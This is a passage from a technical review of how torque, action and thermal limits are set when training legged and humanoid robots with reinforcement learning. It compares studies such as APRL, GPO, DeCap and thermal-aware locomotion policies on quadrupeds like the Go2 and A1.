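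The fall-predicting critic needed tens of thousands of samples before its predictions settled, and the robot had already fallen many times by then. One of its five runs diverged, and Smith and colleagues excluded that run from the results. They note that the same idea had worked on a simpler robot with fewer joints. APRL avoids the problem by using the engineer's existing knowledge that small movements around a standing pose rarely cause a fall.

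The APRL paper states that its method "does not provide a proper 'safety' mechanism", because it does not aim to prevent every failure. The paper describes this as acceptable for a small four-legged robot but warns that it may be a more serious problem for larger ones. Even a reduced number of falls would be too many for an 80 kg humanoid.

### A faster robot with a fixed range

A robot with a fixed range of target angles can walk faster than 0.44 m/s. *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) trained HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot, on the physical robot itself. The policy set target joint angles, and the software clipped them to within a fixed distance of a standing pose. In an office, the robot reached 0.85 m/s after 20,000 control steps, which took a little over eight minutes of movement and 25 minutes in total, with 15 falls.

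HoneyBadger's 0.85 m/s is faster than APRL's 0.62 m/s, but the two speeds aren't directly comparable. HoneyBadger has different motors, used a newer learning algorithm and chose 40 actions a second instead of 20. Its 0.85 m/s is also a maximum reached in evaluation, while APRL's figure is an average. On outdoor cobblestones, HoneyBadger managed only 0.25 m/s. Still, the result weakens the case that a fixed limit must hold a learner back, since a well-chosen range on a suitable robot allowed a fast gait. Bohlinger and colleagues did not test a growing range, so it is unknown whether one would have helped.

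Bohlinger and colleagues did let a different limit vary, the smoothing of the target angles. A low-pass filter protects the robot from the jitter of early exploration but also delays quick reactions, so they replaced it with a filter that smooths strongly when the signal changes slowly and hardly at all when it changes fast. In simulation, the robot performed roughly as well as without a filter, with about as few falls as with the low-pass filter. This limit also loosens when the robot needs more freedom, but within a fraction of a second instead of over an hour of training.

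In simulation, penalties on turning, tilting and torque halved the number of falls compared with a reward for speed alone, and the robot still reached the same target speed.

Bohlinger and colleagues also tried a controller that supplies a ready-made trotting rhythm, which the policy then adjusts. With this controller, the robot never fell during training in simulation. On the real robot, the rhythm often brought joints close to their angle limits and triggered a safety stop. The stop protected the joints, but they blame it for many unnecessary falls. In the office, the robot fell 38 times, more than twice as often as with the controller without the built-in rhythm.

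### Growing torque limits in simulation

A growing range may be more useful when the policy commands torques directly, because the PD controller is then no longer there to steady the joints. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, widen the range of torques during simulated training with a smooth formula:

torque = β × tanh(output ÷ β)

β is the current limit. With β at 8, an output of 4 gives a torque of 3.7 and an output of 20 gives 7.9. When β has grown to 32, their final limit for a four-legged robot, the same outputs give 4.0 and 17.7. Small commands hardly change as the limit grows, so the policy keeps what it has learned about gentle movements, while large commands gain strength. No torque can exceed β, so this is a genuine limit and not a soft one as in APRL.

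Liao and colleagues argue that a narrow range makes learning more reliable because it reduces the random error in each update. In their analysis, the upper bound on the variance of that error is proportional to β², so halving the range cuts the bound to a quarter. They also claim that gradually widening the range leads to a final policy at least as good as one learned with a fixed range, but this is less well supported. The claim rests on comparing upper bounds on the error, and a smaller bound does not prove a smaller error. The two bounds are also equal once β reaches its final value.

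They compared a constant range with three growth curves, on a four-legged and a six-legged robot. The Gompertz curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, did best. Linear growth did worst and often made training unstable. Steady growth alone also did badly in APRL's fixed schedule. But the comparison may reflect how fast the limits grew as much as the shape of the curves. Under the printed settings, if all the curves count steps in the same unit, the linear limit was at its final value at step 3,000, when the Gompertz limit was at about 15% of its final value.

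Liao and colleagues' table of rewards shows that they multiply both the torque limit and the commanded speeds by the same growth factor, so a robot with a growing torque limit also starts with slower commands. Some of the improvement may come from this easier task.

The trained policies then ran on a real Unitree Go2. The policy trained with a growing range stayed up in all ten trials of each of three tests: sideways pushes, difficult terrain and downward force from above. The policy trained with a constant range succeeded in 0%, 20% and 40% of trials, respectively. The difference is large, but the constant-range policies already walked poorly in simulation. On the six-legged robot, for example, one held the body below 0.15 metres when the commanded height was 0.25 metres.

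In simulation, the finished policies used at most about half of the torque that the final limit allowed during ordinary walking. The growing limit therefore helped mainly by shaping how the robot learned. An engineer could probably set a much tighter limit after training, but would first have to check that the robot doesn't need the spare torque to recover from a hard push.

A simpler way to keep torques small early in training is to scale the policy's outputs. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) multiplies each output by 30 on a Unitree B1, whose motors can produce about 140 Nm in either direction. An output of 1 then commands 30 Nm, about a fifth of the maximum. If the software does not clip the outputs, the policy can later learn to command 120 Nm with an output of 4. Scaling requires no schedule or dynamics model, but it only makes large torques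 unlikely at first, so reliable protection requires a separate limit on the motors.

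## The cost of setting limits for each task and joint

Critics of fixed limits say that engineers must tune them for each task, and work on the four-legged robot Olympus seems to support this criticism. Its designers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built it to explore Mars, where low gravity would let it jump over obstacles larger than itself. In *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Olsen and Alexis (2026) trained separate policies for walking, jumping and turning the body in mid-air, and gave each task its own limits.

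### Three sets of limits on one robot

Each leg has one motor that swings it sideways and two that bend and extend it.

| Setting | Walking | Turning in flight | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque, sideways motor | 10 Nm | 12 Nm | 18.0 Nm (full) |
| Maximum torque, other two motors | 10 Nm | 12 Nm | 24.8 Nm (full) |
| Action range, sideways motor | 60° | 90° | 15° |
| Action range, other two motors | 60° | 90° | 90° |
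| Ran on the real robot | No | Yes | No |

Only the turning policy ran on the real robot, so the torque limits for walking and jumping applied only in simulation. The 12 Nm limit and the joint angle limits, which keep the legs from hitting each other, applied both in simulation and on the robot. Olsen and Alexis also trained the turning policy with a braking rule under which the motors could only slow a joint down once it passed a set speed. They used this rule only in simulation.

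On the real robot, the researchers slowed the legs with a filter that averaged 20 samples, because the floating test platform was unstable. A 90° roll took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.96 seconds in simulation without the filter. The platform also blocked the legs during pitch tests, so they trained another policy with hip movement limited to 5° either way. Both restrictions came from the test equipment, not the task on Mars.

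### What one shared limit would cost

Olsen and Alexis did not test a shared limit, but a rough calculation gives its effect on jumping. A motor's work is its torque times the angle it turns through. If the legs push through the same angle with 10 Nm instead of 24.8 Nm, they supply about 40% of the energy, and the jump shrinks to roughly 40% of its original size. The longest forward jump would drop from 3.9 metres to about 1.6, too short for the 2.1-metre crater that Olympus crossed in a simulated mission, and the highest vertical jump from 3.1 metres to about 1.3. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because a motor's torque falls at high speed and a weaker push is slower.

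Giving every task the full torque limit would leave jumping unchanged but loosen the limit on turning, where the legs swing with almost no load. A free leg with twice the torque accelerates about twice as fast. Walking might not suffer, since the rewards for all the Olympus policies already penalize torque. A shared action range has the same problem, because Olympus needs a wide sideways range to turn in flight, which it does by swinging its legs as counterweights, while a jump needs little sideways movement.

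Separate limits also have to change at the right moment. In the simulated mission, the robot switches to the turning policy when it rises above 0.6 metres and back to the jumping policy when it falls below 0.9 metres. If the robot enforced each policy's torque limit, a late switch back would leave it with about half its full leg torque for landing.

The limits seem to need little tuning. Two torque limits and a handful of angles cover all the tasks, since the full torques come from the motors' specifications. By comparison, the reward formulas for the same policies contain 24 numbered width settings, which determine how quickly a reward falls as the robot gets further from its target.

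The Olympus example therefore supports the critics' argument about tight limits but not about loose ones. The 24.8 Nm maximum is a property of the motor, so it holds for every task. The 10 Nm limit is based on a judgement of how much torque walking needs, and another task may need more.

### A formula for each joint's range

Setting every action range by hand on a humanoid with 29 joints would require an engineer to choose 29 numbers for each task. *HumanX* instead sets each range to a quarter of the joint's torque limit divided by its gain kp. *BeyondMimic* (2025), which trains humanoids to copy human motion, uses the same rule. The rule assumes that each joint's maximum torque is proportional to the load the joint will carry.

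The gain can come from a formula too:

kp = inertia × (2π × 10)²

The inertia is the motor's inertia reflected to the joint, and the 10 is a chosen natural frequency in hertz. Neither kp nor the distance the target moves per unit of output has to be tuned for each joint. For example, a joint with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² gets a kp of 39.5 Nm per radian, and if its torque limit is 40 Nm, an output of 1 moves the target by 0.25 radians.

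Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, tested these rules on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Using the same action scales and torque limits throughout, one policy followed 1,024 motions it had not trained on, including walking, dancing and stretching, without falling. The centre of each joint's range moved with the motion the robot was copying, which lets a modest range cover very different postures. A version with a fixed centre also completed every motion, but its joint angle error was 5% larger.

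The formulas saved work but did not clearly improve accuracy. With hand-set gains and a single action scale for all joints, the robot again completed every motion. Its joint angle error was 3% smaller than with the formulas, and its body orientation error was 8% larger. The torque limits in these tests were the actuators' own maxima, so the results show that a loose limit can serve many tasks but provide little evidence about tight limits.

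### Limits taken from measured motion

Another way to set tight limits is to measure what an existing policy does. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* presents DeCap, a training method that takes this approach on the G1. Its designers recorded the joint movements of an ordinary walking policy and used them to choose separate limits for two groups of joints.

| Quantity | Limit for the arms | Limit for the legs and waist |
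|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the action | 5 rad/s | 20 rad/s |
| Joint acceleration | 20 rad/s² | 600 rad/s² |
| Joint torque | 4 Nm | 20 Nm |
| Joint velocity | 1.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s |

They set the leg limits near the range they had observed, so that the robot could still react to uneven ground, but set the arm limits near the lower end of the observed range. Walking needs little arm movement, and they judged that most of the other arm movement they saw was oscillation produced by the policy.

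These are training constraints, but the engineer has to choose the same kind of number as for a fixed limit. The approach has two weaknesses that would also apply to fixed limits. It requires a working policy, which a robot learning from scratch does not have. It also measures what the policy does rather than what the gears can survive, so a limit near the observed range could still permit damage.

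### A penalty that starts at 70% of the limit

Like Constraints as Terminations (CaT), DeCap discourages violations by removing a share, δ, of the robot's future reward. CaT does this only after a violation. DeCap starts at 70% of the limit:

u = (value ÷ limit − 0.7) ÷ 0.3

δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)^κ)

The value of p is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs, and κ sets how steeply δ rises. At κ = 2, an arm torque of 2.8 Nm gives a δ of 0, 3.4 Nm gives 0.375, and the limit of 4 Nm gives 0.5. Above the limit, δ rises towards 1 as the violation gets larger.

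The penalty stays finite at the limit, so training doesn't need the temporary relaxation that Kim and colleagues added to their logarithmic barrier. But when κ is high, the policy gains almost nothing unless it backs far away from the limit. At κ = 6, for example, torques of 3.4 and 4 Nm give δ values of 0.49 and 0.50.

### Violations and walking accuracy in simulation

The DeCap paper compares its method with five others. The first is an ordinary policy with one smoothness penalty, on changes in its output, and the second is a stronger version with the two smoothness penalties described earlier. The third, LCP, limits how sharply the output may respond to the sensors. The last two are a logarithmic barrier and CaT. The percentages below are shares of time steps in which at least one joint exceeded a limit. The task return is the reward for following speed commands.

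| Method | Arm acceleration | Leg acceleration | Arm action rate | Leg action rate | Speed error (m/s) | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothness penalty | 7.90% | 5.10% | 6.20% | 6.80% | 0.28 | 39.02 |
| LCP | 0.92% | 2.09% | 1.24% | 1.26% | 0.28 | 30.73 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.15% | 1.22% | 0.31 | 32.02 |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.43% | 0.25% | 0.29 | 34.17 |
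| Two smoothness penalties | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.30 | 36.02 |
| DeCap, from 70%, κ = 2 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.30 | 35.00 |
| DeCap, from 70%, κ = 3 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.35 | 34.95 |
| DeCap, from 70%, κ = 6 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.38 | 34.50 |
| DeCap, from 90%, κ = 2 | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.30 | 37.20 |
| DeCap, from 50%, κ = 2 | 3.50% | 1.13% | 4.02% | 0.82% | 0.40 | 27.45 |

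Raising κ from 2 to 6 nearly eliminated violations but increased the speed error from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s. (The paper's text gives a return of 34.95 for κ = 6, where its table has 34.50.)

Starting the penalty at 50% of the limit was too cautious and made training collapse. The robot lost future reward for ordinary movements, followed commands poorly, and broke the arm acceleration limit 35 times as often as when the penalty started at 70%.

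Two well-tuned smoothness penalties came close to the standard DeCap setting, with a slightly higher return and slightly higher violation rates on three of the four measures. Starting DeCap's penalty at 90% gave a still higher return, with roughly the same violation rates as the smoothness penalties. Choosing between 70% and 90% means weighing fewer violations against a better walk.

The CaT result is the most direct evidence about sharing limits between joints. DeCap's designers trained CaT with the leg limits for the whole body, which let its arms change their commands at 20 rad/s, but then counted every arm command change above 5 rad/s as a violation. CaT's arm violation rate of 1.43% therefore reflects the shared limit more than any weakness in CaT.

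A version of DeCap without the early penalty helps separate the effects of the two changes. The average arm action rate was 1.63 rad/s with CaT, 0.83 with separate limits alone and 0.65 with the early penalty as well. Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate limits, although the version without the early penalty also appears to punish small violations more heavily than CaT.

### The same policies on a real G1

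DeCap's designers then ran three of the policies on a real G1, walking the same paths three times each.

| Average | CaT | Two smoothness penalties | DeCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm action rate, simulation (rad/s) | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.65 |
| Arm action rate, real robot (rad/s) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Arm acceleration, simulation (rad/s²) | 7.19 | 7.32 | 3.80 |
| Arm acceleration, real robot (rad/s²) | 3.77 | 3.82 | 1.75 |
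| Leg acceleration, simulation (rad/s²) | 25.80 | 16.82 | 14.13 |
| Leg acceleration, real robot (rad/s²) | 11.20 | 11.37 | 10.72 |
| Leg energy measure, simulation | 8.68 | 6.87 | 6.90 |
| Leg energy measure, real robot | 4.09 | 4.19 | 3.06 |

With the smoothness penalties, the real robot's arm commands changed 2.5 times as fast as with DeCap. The ratio was about the same in simulation, so the move to hardware did not cause the difference. The policy trained with smoothness penalties had looked competitive in simulation because it met the limits almost as often and followed commands just as well, but its average arm movement was already much larger. In the legs, where DeCap's limits are loose, the two policies differed little in acceleration. DeCap's legs used 27% less energy on the real robot, an advantage not seen in simulation.

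### One set of limits on five surfaces

The G1 also walked on five kinds of ground. Motion sensors recorded how fast its head, torso and wrist rotated, and lower values mean a steadier robot. These are the results for the wrist, in radians per second:

| Surface | CaT | Two smoothness penalties | DeCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Grass | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gravel | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
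| Slopes | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Inverse slopes | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

DeCap had the lowest average on every surface, using the same limits on all of them. Each average comes from three trials with a wide spread, about 0.3 on gravel, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the two best policies averaged 0.53 and 0.52 at the head on slopes.

The result is evidence against the claim that engineers must retune limits whenever conditions change. It is weaker evidence about whether they must retune when the task changes, because the robot was walking every time. The smoothness penalties also kept the same weights on all five surfaces, and the robot with those penalties also walked, but less steadily.

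In a harder test, the robot had a 1.2 kg load attached to its right hand, which neither policy had trained with. It completed every run with DeCap, while an operator had to step in to keep it stable with the comparison policy. Holding 1.2 kg at a horizontal distance of 35 cm from the shoulder takes 4.1 Nm, even without the arm's own weight, which is more than DeCap's 4 Nm limit for the arms. The robot could exceed this limit because the limit applied only during training. If software had clipped the torque at 4 Nm, an outstretched arm might have sagged.

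Other tasks would conflict with the arm limits more clearly. A single shoulder joint turning at 1.5 rad/s moves a hand 60 cm from the joint at only 0.9 m/s, which is too slow for a hard throw or a quick grab at a railing. The DeCap paper also says that different actuators may need new limits, and it lists choosing limits by hand as one of the method's main weaknesses.

### Choosing a limit or searching for a weight

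Unlike a physical limit, a penalty weight has to be found by searching, which is slow. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ECO* that testing a single weight can take hours or days of training. Each of Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training runs took about 25 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, the four additional runs that a single setting may require would take more than four days. Kim and colleagues say that tuning a whole reward often takes several months.

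The search can also fail. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tried a grid of settings for two fixed-weight penalties, based on quadratic and logarithmic barriers, on their simulated B1. Even with the settings they selected, the estimated probability of exceeding the tilt threshold was between 0.16 and 0.60.

Even a limit in physical units sometimes has to be found by search. Huang and colleagues wanted BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, to walk on as little energy as possible. No data sheet lists that minimum, so they adjusted an energy limit in steps. The robot used less than half the energy of one trained with ordinary penalties. They warn that combining an energy limit with others, such as one on self-collision, can leave a humanoid too little freedom to find a stable gait.

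DeCap needs eight limits, two values of p, a starting point and κ, while the smoothness penalties it replaces need only one or two weights. Its advantage is that an engineer can take the eight limits from recorded motion and see what each one means.

Setting limits for each task can even save work. Kim and colleagues made a Mini-cheetah crawl under an obstacle by changing only the permitted body height and hip angles. They made it bound instead of trot by changing the timing of its footfalls. They had to train again for each new motion, but they kept the same reward.

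Fixed limits and reward penalties both require someone to decide how much risk to accept. A limit expresses that decision in newton-metres or radians per second, so a colleague can compare it with a gearbox rating or the application's risk assessment, which isn't possible with a penalty weight.

### A procedure for choosing a limit

The following procedure combines the methods described so far. No study has tested it as a whole. It assumes the robot already has a usable policy in simulation.

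1. Find the highest value that the motor, the gearbox and any people nearby can tolerate. No task may exceed it.
2. Run the existing policy through the hardest version of the task, including pushes, stumbles and the heaviest load, and record each joint's peaks. Averages are a poor guide. DeCap's leg acceleration averaged 14 rad/s² in simulation, against a limit of 600.
3. Group the joints by function. Give those that keep the robot upright a limit above their recovery peaks, and give a tight one to those that the task hardly uses.
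4. Retrain with these limits and a penalty that starts at 70 to 90% of them.
5. Tighten one group at a time, and stop when the task score drops or falls become more common.
6. Enforce a slightly looser fixed limit on the robot and count how often it acts.
7. Before a new task, repeat the recording. If the peaks stay within the limits, keep them.

Suppose a knee motor can produce 60 Nm but its gearbox can withstand only 45 Nm. In simulation, the knee peaks at 18 Nm in ordinary walking and 32 Nm when the robot recovers from a push. The engineer might train with a limit of 36 Nm, start the penalty at 70% of that limit (about 25 Nm), and clip the torque at 40 Nm on the real robot. Ordinary walking then incurs no penalty, recovering from a push incurs some, and the clip protects the gearbox if the policy fails.

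If the robot later has to climb stairs with a load and the knee torque peaks at 43 Nm, the engineer can raise the clip to 44 Nm, which leaves a margin of only 1 Nm below the gearbox's rating. The engineer has to decide whether that margin is enough or whether to use a lighter load or a stronger gearbox.

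## When heat, battery charge and wear change the safe limit

A 40 Nm torque limit protects a gearbox equally well throughout a run, but it may not protect the motor, because a hot motor can tolerate less torque than a cold one. A low battery or a worn motor also changes what a joint can safely do.

### How torque heats a motor

Most of a motor's heat comes from the current in its windings. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. The simplest thermal model treats the motor as a single lump of metal:

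heat capacity × rate of warming = k × torque² − (temperature − surroundings) ÷ thermal resistance

The constant k converts squared torque to watts. If the torque stays constant, the motor warms until it loses heat as fast as it produces it:

final temperature rise = thermal resistance × k × torque²

The thermal resistance times the heat capacity gives the time constant, the time in which the motor covers 63% of the way to its final temperature. The continuous torque is the torque at which the final temperature equals the motor's limit, so the motor can hold it indefinitely. At n times the continuous torque, a cold motor reaches the limit after

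time = time constant × ln(n² ÷ (n² − 1))

At twice the continuous torque, the motor's final temperature rise would be four times the permitted rise, so it reaches its limit after a quarter of the final rise. From cold, this takes ln(4 ÷ 3), or about 0.29, time constants. For a motor with a time constant of 15 minutes, that is 4 minutes 19 seconds. If the same motor starts at 80% of its permitted rise, it reaches the limit in 58 seconds.

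A fixed torque limit cannot suit both a cold and a warm motor. If the limit is set at the motor's continuous torque, the robot cannot use harmless bursts above it, but with any higher limit the motor can overheat if the load lasts long enough.

In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how long the upper-arm actuators of a humanoid arm can sustain different torques. Each actuator can produce 56 Nm for 30 minutes, but 180 Nm for only 26 seconds. When the arm handled a 20 kg load for a minute, the elbow torque exceeded 100 Nm. A limit of 56 Nm would have ruled out this lift, while a limit of 180 Nm would allow an actuator to overheat in under half a minute.

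The arm also shows that the simple model fails for short overloads. Its measured thermal resistances and heat capacities give time constants of 14 to 20 minutes. With these values, the formula predicts that 180 Nm is safe for the first shoulder joint for nearly two minutes, more than four times the rated 26 seconds. This is too long because the windings heat up before the heat can spread to the casing. For short overloads, the RAIPAL team uses a stricter rule that keeps torque² × time constant.

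Moving a motor with an 80 °C limit from a 20 °C room to a 35 °C one reduces the torque it can sustain continuously by 13%. The resistance of its copper windings also rises by about 22% between 25 and 80 °C, so the same torque produces more heat in a warm motor.

### A limit that reads the motor's temperature

The thermal model can set the torque limit while the robot runs. If s is the share of the permitted rise that the motor has already used, and h is the look-ahead time divided by the time constant, the highest constant torque that stays within the temperature limit is

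continuous torque × √[(1 − s × e^−h) ÷ (1 − e^−h)]

With a look-ahead of 90 seconds and a time constant of 15 minutes, the rule gives these values:

| Share of the permitted rise already used | Permitted torque, relative to the continuous torque |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The same formula produces a different limit as the motor's temperature changes. At torques this high, a real controller would also need to model the windings separately.

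*Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) describes software that adjusts the limit on wire tension to the motor's temperature in a humanoid whose motors pull on wires like muscles. The software estimates the temperature of the motor's core from the wire tension and a sensor on the motor's housing. It then plans the highest tensions for the next 30 seconds that bring the core to 80 °C without exceeding it.

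In a test on one motor, the software allowed a tension of about 200 N for the first 90 seconds and then reduced it to hold the core at its temperature limit. A fixed limit would have had to be about 100 N from the start. The 90 seconds agrees well with the simple model, which predicts 86 seconds, or 0.29 of the housing's time constant of about 300 seconds from the data-sheet values.

Many robots have a cruder limit of this kind, a shutdown temperature. The Unitree Go2 shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 °C. This protects the motor, but the robot can no longer walk. Gradually reducing torque can also make a walking robot fall, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues warn that their limiter could cause severe trouble for walking. Researchers have therefore tried to train policies that keep the motors cool enough to avoid triggering the limit.

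### Why reinforcement learning struggles with slow heating

A leg motor warms over tens of minutes, while a training episode in simulation typically lasts about 20 seconds. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Go2 in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. A gait change that adds 10 watts of heat to a motor adds 200 joules in 20 seconds. Because the motor's heat capacity is 421 joules per degree, it ends the episode only about 0.5 °C warmer. If the robot kept walking that way, the motor's final temperature would be about 20 °C higher.

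A penalty on temperature therefore differs little between a good gait and a bad one. It depends far more on the temperature at the start of the episode, which the policy cannot control. Discounting makes the problem worse, as it does for slow gear wear, because a shutdown 15 minutes away has practically no weight in training.

The studies below replace the temperature in the reward with a quantity that responds immediately to torque. Extending the episodes to an hour would require far more computing time, and the learning algorithm would still have to identify which of 180,000 decisions had overheated the motor.

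### Penalizing fast heating in Olaf and the A1

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking robot that looks like Disney's animated snowman. Small motors in its slim neck carry a large head under a costume that makes overheating more likely. The team gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and penalized any heating faster than an allowance, in degrees per second:

allowance = 0.312 × (80 − temperature)

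At 75 °C the motor is allowed to warm by at most 1.6 °C per second, and at 80 °C it must not warm at all. At 85 °C it must cool by 1.6 °C per second, the rate the thermal model predicts with no torque. Researchers call this kind of condition a control barrier function. The heating rate responds immediately to the torque, so the policy receives the penalty as soon as it causes the heating.

The researchers tested the neck by making Olaf look upward while slowly turning its head from side to side. Without the thermal reward, the neck-pitch motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to prevent damage. With the reward, the policy used less torque from early on, and tracking errors were only slightly larger. Near 80 °C, the policy moved the head toward a more level position, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. In a one-hour run, the motor settled at 77.3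 °C, and the joints deviated from the animation by an average of 0.14 radians (8 degrees).

Olaf's neck is an easier case than a leg because it heats quickly. The fitted model implies a thermal time constant of about 26 seconds, so an ordinary training episode can include much of the warming.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, applied the same kind of reward to the twelve leg motors of a Unitree A1, with a threshold of 60 °C. Because the motors hardly warm during an episode, the researchers started them at random temperatures, up to 10 °C above the threshold, so that the policy would train with hot motors. They also added payloads of up to 4 kg and steady outside forces.

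The real A1 then carried 3 kg at a commanded speed of 1 m/s on flat ground. A policy trained without the thermal reward ran for about 7 minutes before a front knee motor overheated. The policy that sensed temperature ran for over 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The outdoor runs started at different motor temperatures. A warm start could have made the first run end sooner, but a cool start is unlikely to explain why the second stayed below the threshold for so long.

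In simulation, the thermal policy substantially reduced joint torques by making the robot stand taller, while the vertical forces on its feet stayed about the same. When a leg is straighter, the force from the ground passes closer to the knee, so the knee needs less torque to carry the same weight.

### Penalizing the predicted final temperature on the Go2

Ségas and colleagues argue that a penalty on the heating rate still mixes the effect of the gait with that of the motor's starting temperature, because the same gait warms a cold motor quickly and a hot one hardly at all. They instead penalize the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept its current gait.

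To predict it, they built a thermal model of the Go2 with thirteen connected parts, the twelve motors and the body. They fitted it to two recordings of more than four hours each. On 21 other recordings, which included a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kg, its average error was below 1 °C. During training, the program does the following at each step:

1. It averages each joint's squared torque and speed over about one second.
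2. It solves thirteen equations for the temperatures at which every part would lose heat as fast as it gained it, assuming a 30 °C room.
3. It scores each motor from 0 at 40 °C to 1 at 80 °C, with higher scores above that.
4. It combines the twelve scores in a way that gives the hottest motors most of the weight, and subtracts a share of the result from the reward.

The combined score is (average of score²⁰)^(1/20). If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the rest for 40 °C, the combined score is 0.88. If all twelve are heading for 60 °C, it is 0.5. A plain average would give 0.08 and 0.5, so it would favor the gait that overheats one motor, even though the robot shuts down when any single motor is too hot.

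The policy has no temperature input. On flat ground with a 5 kg payload at 1 m/s, the robot walked for 174 minutes and covered 10.0 km before the battery ran out. Its hottest motor was 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. With a policy trained without the thermal reward, the robot shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km, although the room was 4 °C cooler. The robot drew 142 watts with the thermal policy and 244 watts with the other. Like the A1, the robot trained with the thermal reward had learned to walk on straighter legs.

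On a factory circuit with a steep staircase and ramps, the robot, carrying no payload, completed 47 laps on one battery with the thermal policy but overheated after 25 laps with the other policy.

The comparison on the real robot makes the new reward look more important than it probably is. In simulation with 5 kg, the predicted final temperature of the hottest motor was 131 °C for the ordinary policy and 72 °C for the thermal one. Adding an ordinary penalty on squared torque, as strong as training could tolerate, lowered the ordinary policy's temperature to 80 °C, which is 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. Ségas and colleagues did not report an endurance test of that policy on the real robot, so its running time is unknown.

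On simulated stairs, the thermal reward increased the error in following speed commands by 18 to 19%, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a command of 0.8 m/s. The squared-torque penalty increased it by a similar amount.

Spreading the work between joints can also prevent overheating. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation* (Matsuzawa, Irie et al., 2026), the hip motors of a Go2 with wheels on its feet reached 85 °C under the manufacturer's controller, and redistributing torque between the joints suppressed the overheating. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (Jorgensen, Holley et al., 2019) used a thermal model to choose postures in which NASA's humanoid Valkyrie could cool its overheated joints.

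### A cool robot that walks too cautiously

Qian and colleagues noticed that their policy made the A1 walk conservatively even when its motors were cool, which limited it on steep slopes and stairs. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), a paper from the same university, Wan, Lin and colleagues blame such caution on the heavy weights that designers often give to temperature penalties. They argue that one network cannot easily learn both an agile gait and one that keeps the motors cool. When they trained a single policy with a thermal reward on difficult terrain, the robot ended up standing still.

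Their remedy uses two networks. The first learns to walk on varied terrain with no thermal reward, and the researchers then freeze it. The second senses the motor temperatures and learns a correction:

target angle = default angle + output of the walking policy + correction

A small penalty on the squared correction keeps the correction near zero unless it is useful. The thermal penalty multiplies the rate of heating by a weight that depends on temperature. According to the text, this weight is almost zero in a cool motor and rises exponentially from about 50 °C, but the printed formula takes a minimum where a maximum would match this description. With the stated settings, the weight is 3% of its full value at 50 °C, 50% at 58 °C and 100% at 60 °C.

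With motors at 30 °C, the simulated robot responded to speed commands almost exactly as it did without the correction. The single thermal policy responded slowly even then. Wan and colleagues also sent robots with a 3 kg payload up simulated stairs and slopes, 300 times for each combination of policy and starting temperature:

| Starting temperature | Walking policy alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
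| 30 °C | Over 99% successful | Nearly the same |
| 50 °C | Over 99% successful | Slightly less successful, and about 6% slower |
| 58 °C | About 70% overheated | Under 10% overheated, but about 70% drifted off course on stairs and 45% on slopes |

At 58 °C, the correction often turned the robot away from the climb to slow the heating. This protects the motors, but it could send the robot over the edge of a narrow staircase. The gap in overheating also corresponds to a small difference in temperature. On the stairs, the average peak was 59.3 °C with the correction and 60.7 °C without it, and the threshold was 60 °C.

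The single thermal policy got stuck or fell on the stairs, but this comparison is less fair because the researchers did its thermal training on nearly flat ground, after it had failed to learn on difficult terrain. Its slow responses on flat ground are better evidence that it was needlessly cautious.

In outdoor tests, a real A1 carried 3 kg on a 650-metre path with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. With the walking policy alone, a front knee motor overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along. With the single thermal policy, the robot lost its balance going down stairs. With the correction, it finished in about 13 minutes, and no motor reached 50 °C. It stopped because it had reached the end of the path, so it could probably have walked for longer.

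The Go2 results suggest that a single network can do better than Wan and colleagues expect. Ségas and colleagues' thermal policy climbed steps of about 19.5 cm on the factory circuit, and they started its thermal reward only after it had learned the terrain. But that policy always uses its cool gait and cannot switch to a faster, hotter one for a short sprint when the motors are cold, as a policy that senses temperature could.

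### Battery voltage

A battery's voltage drops as it empties, and drops further whenever the motors draw a large current. Voltage sets the edge of a motor's torque-speed envelope. In the earlier example of a 48-volt motor, a drop to 40 volts lowers its top speed at full torque from 240 to 160 rad/s. A limit that was just inside the envelope on a full battery may then be outside it.

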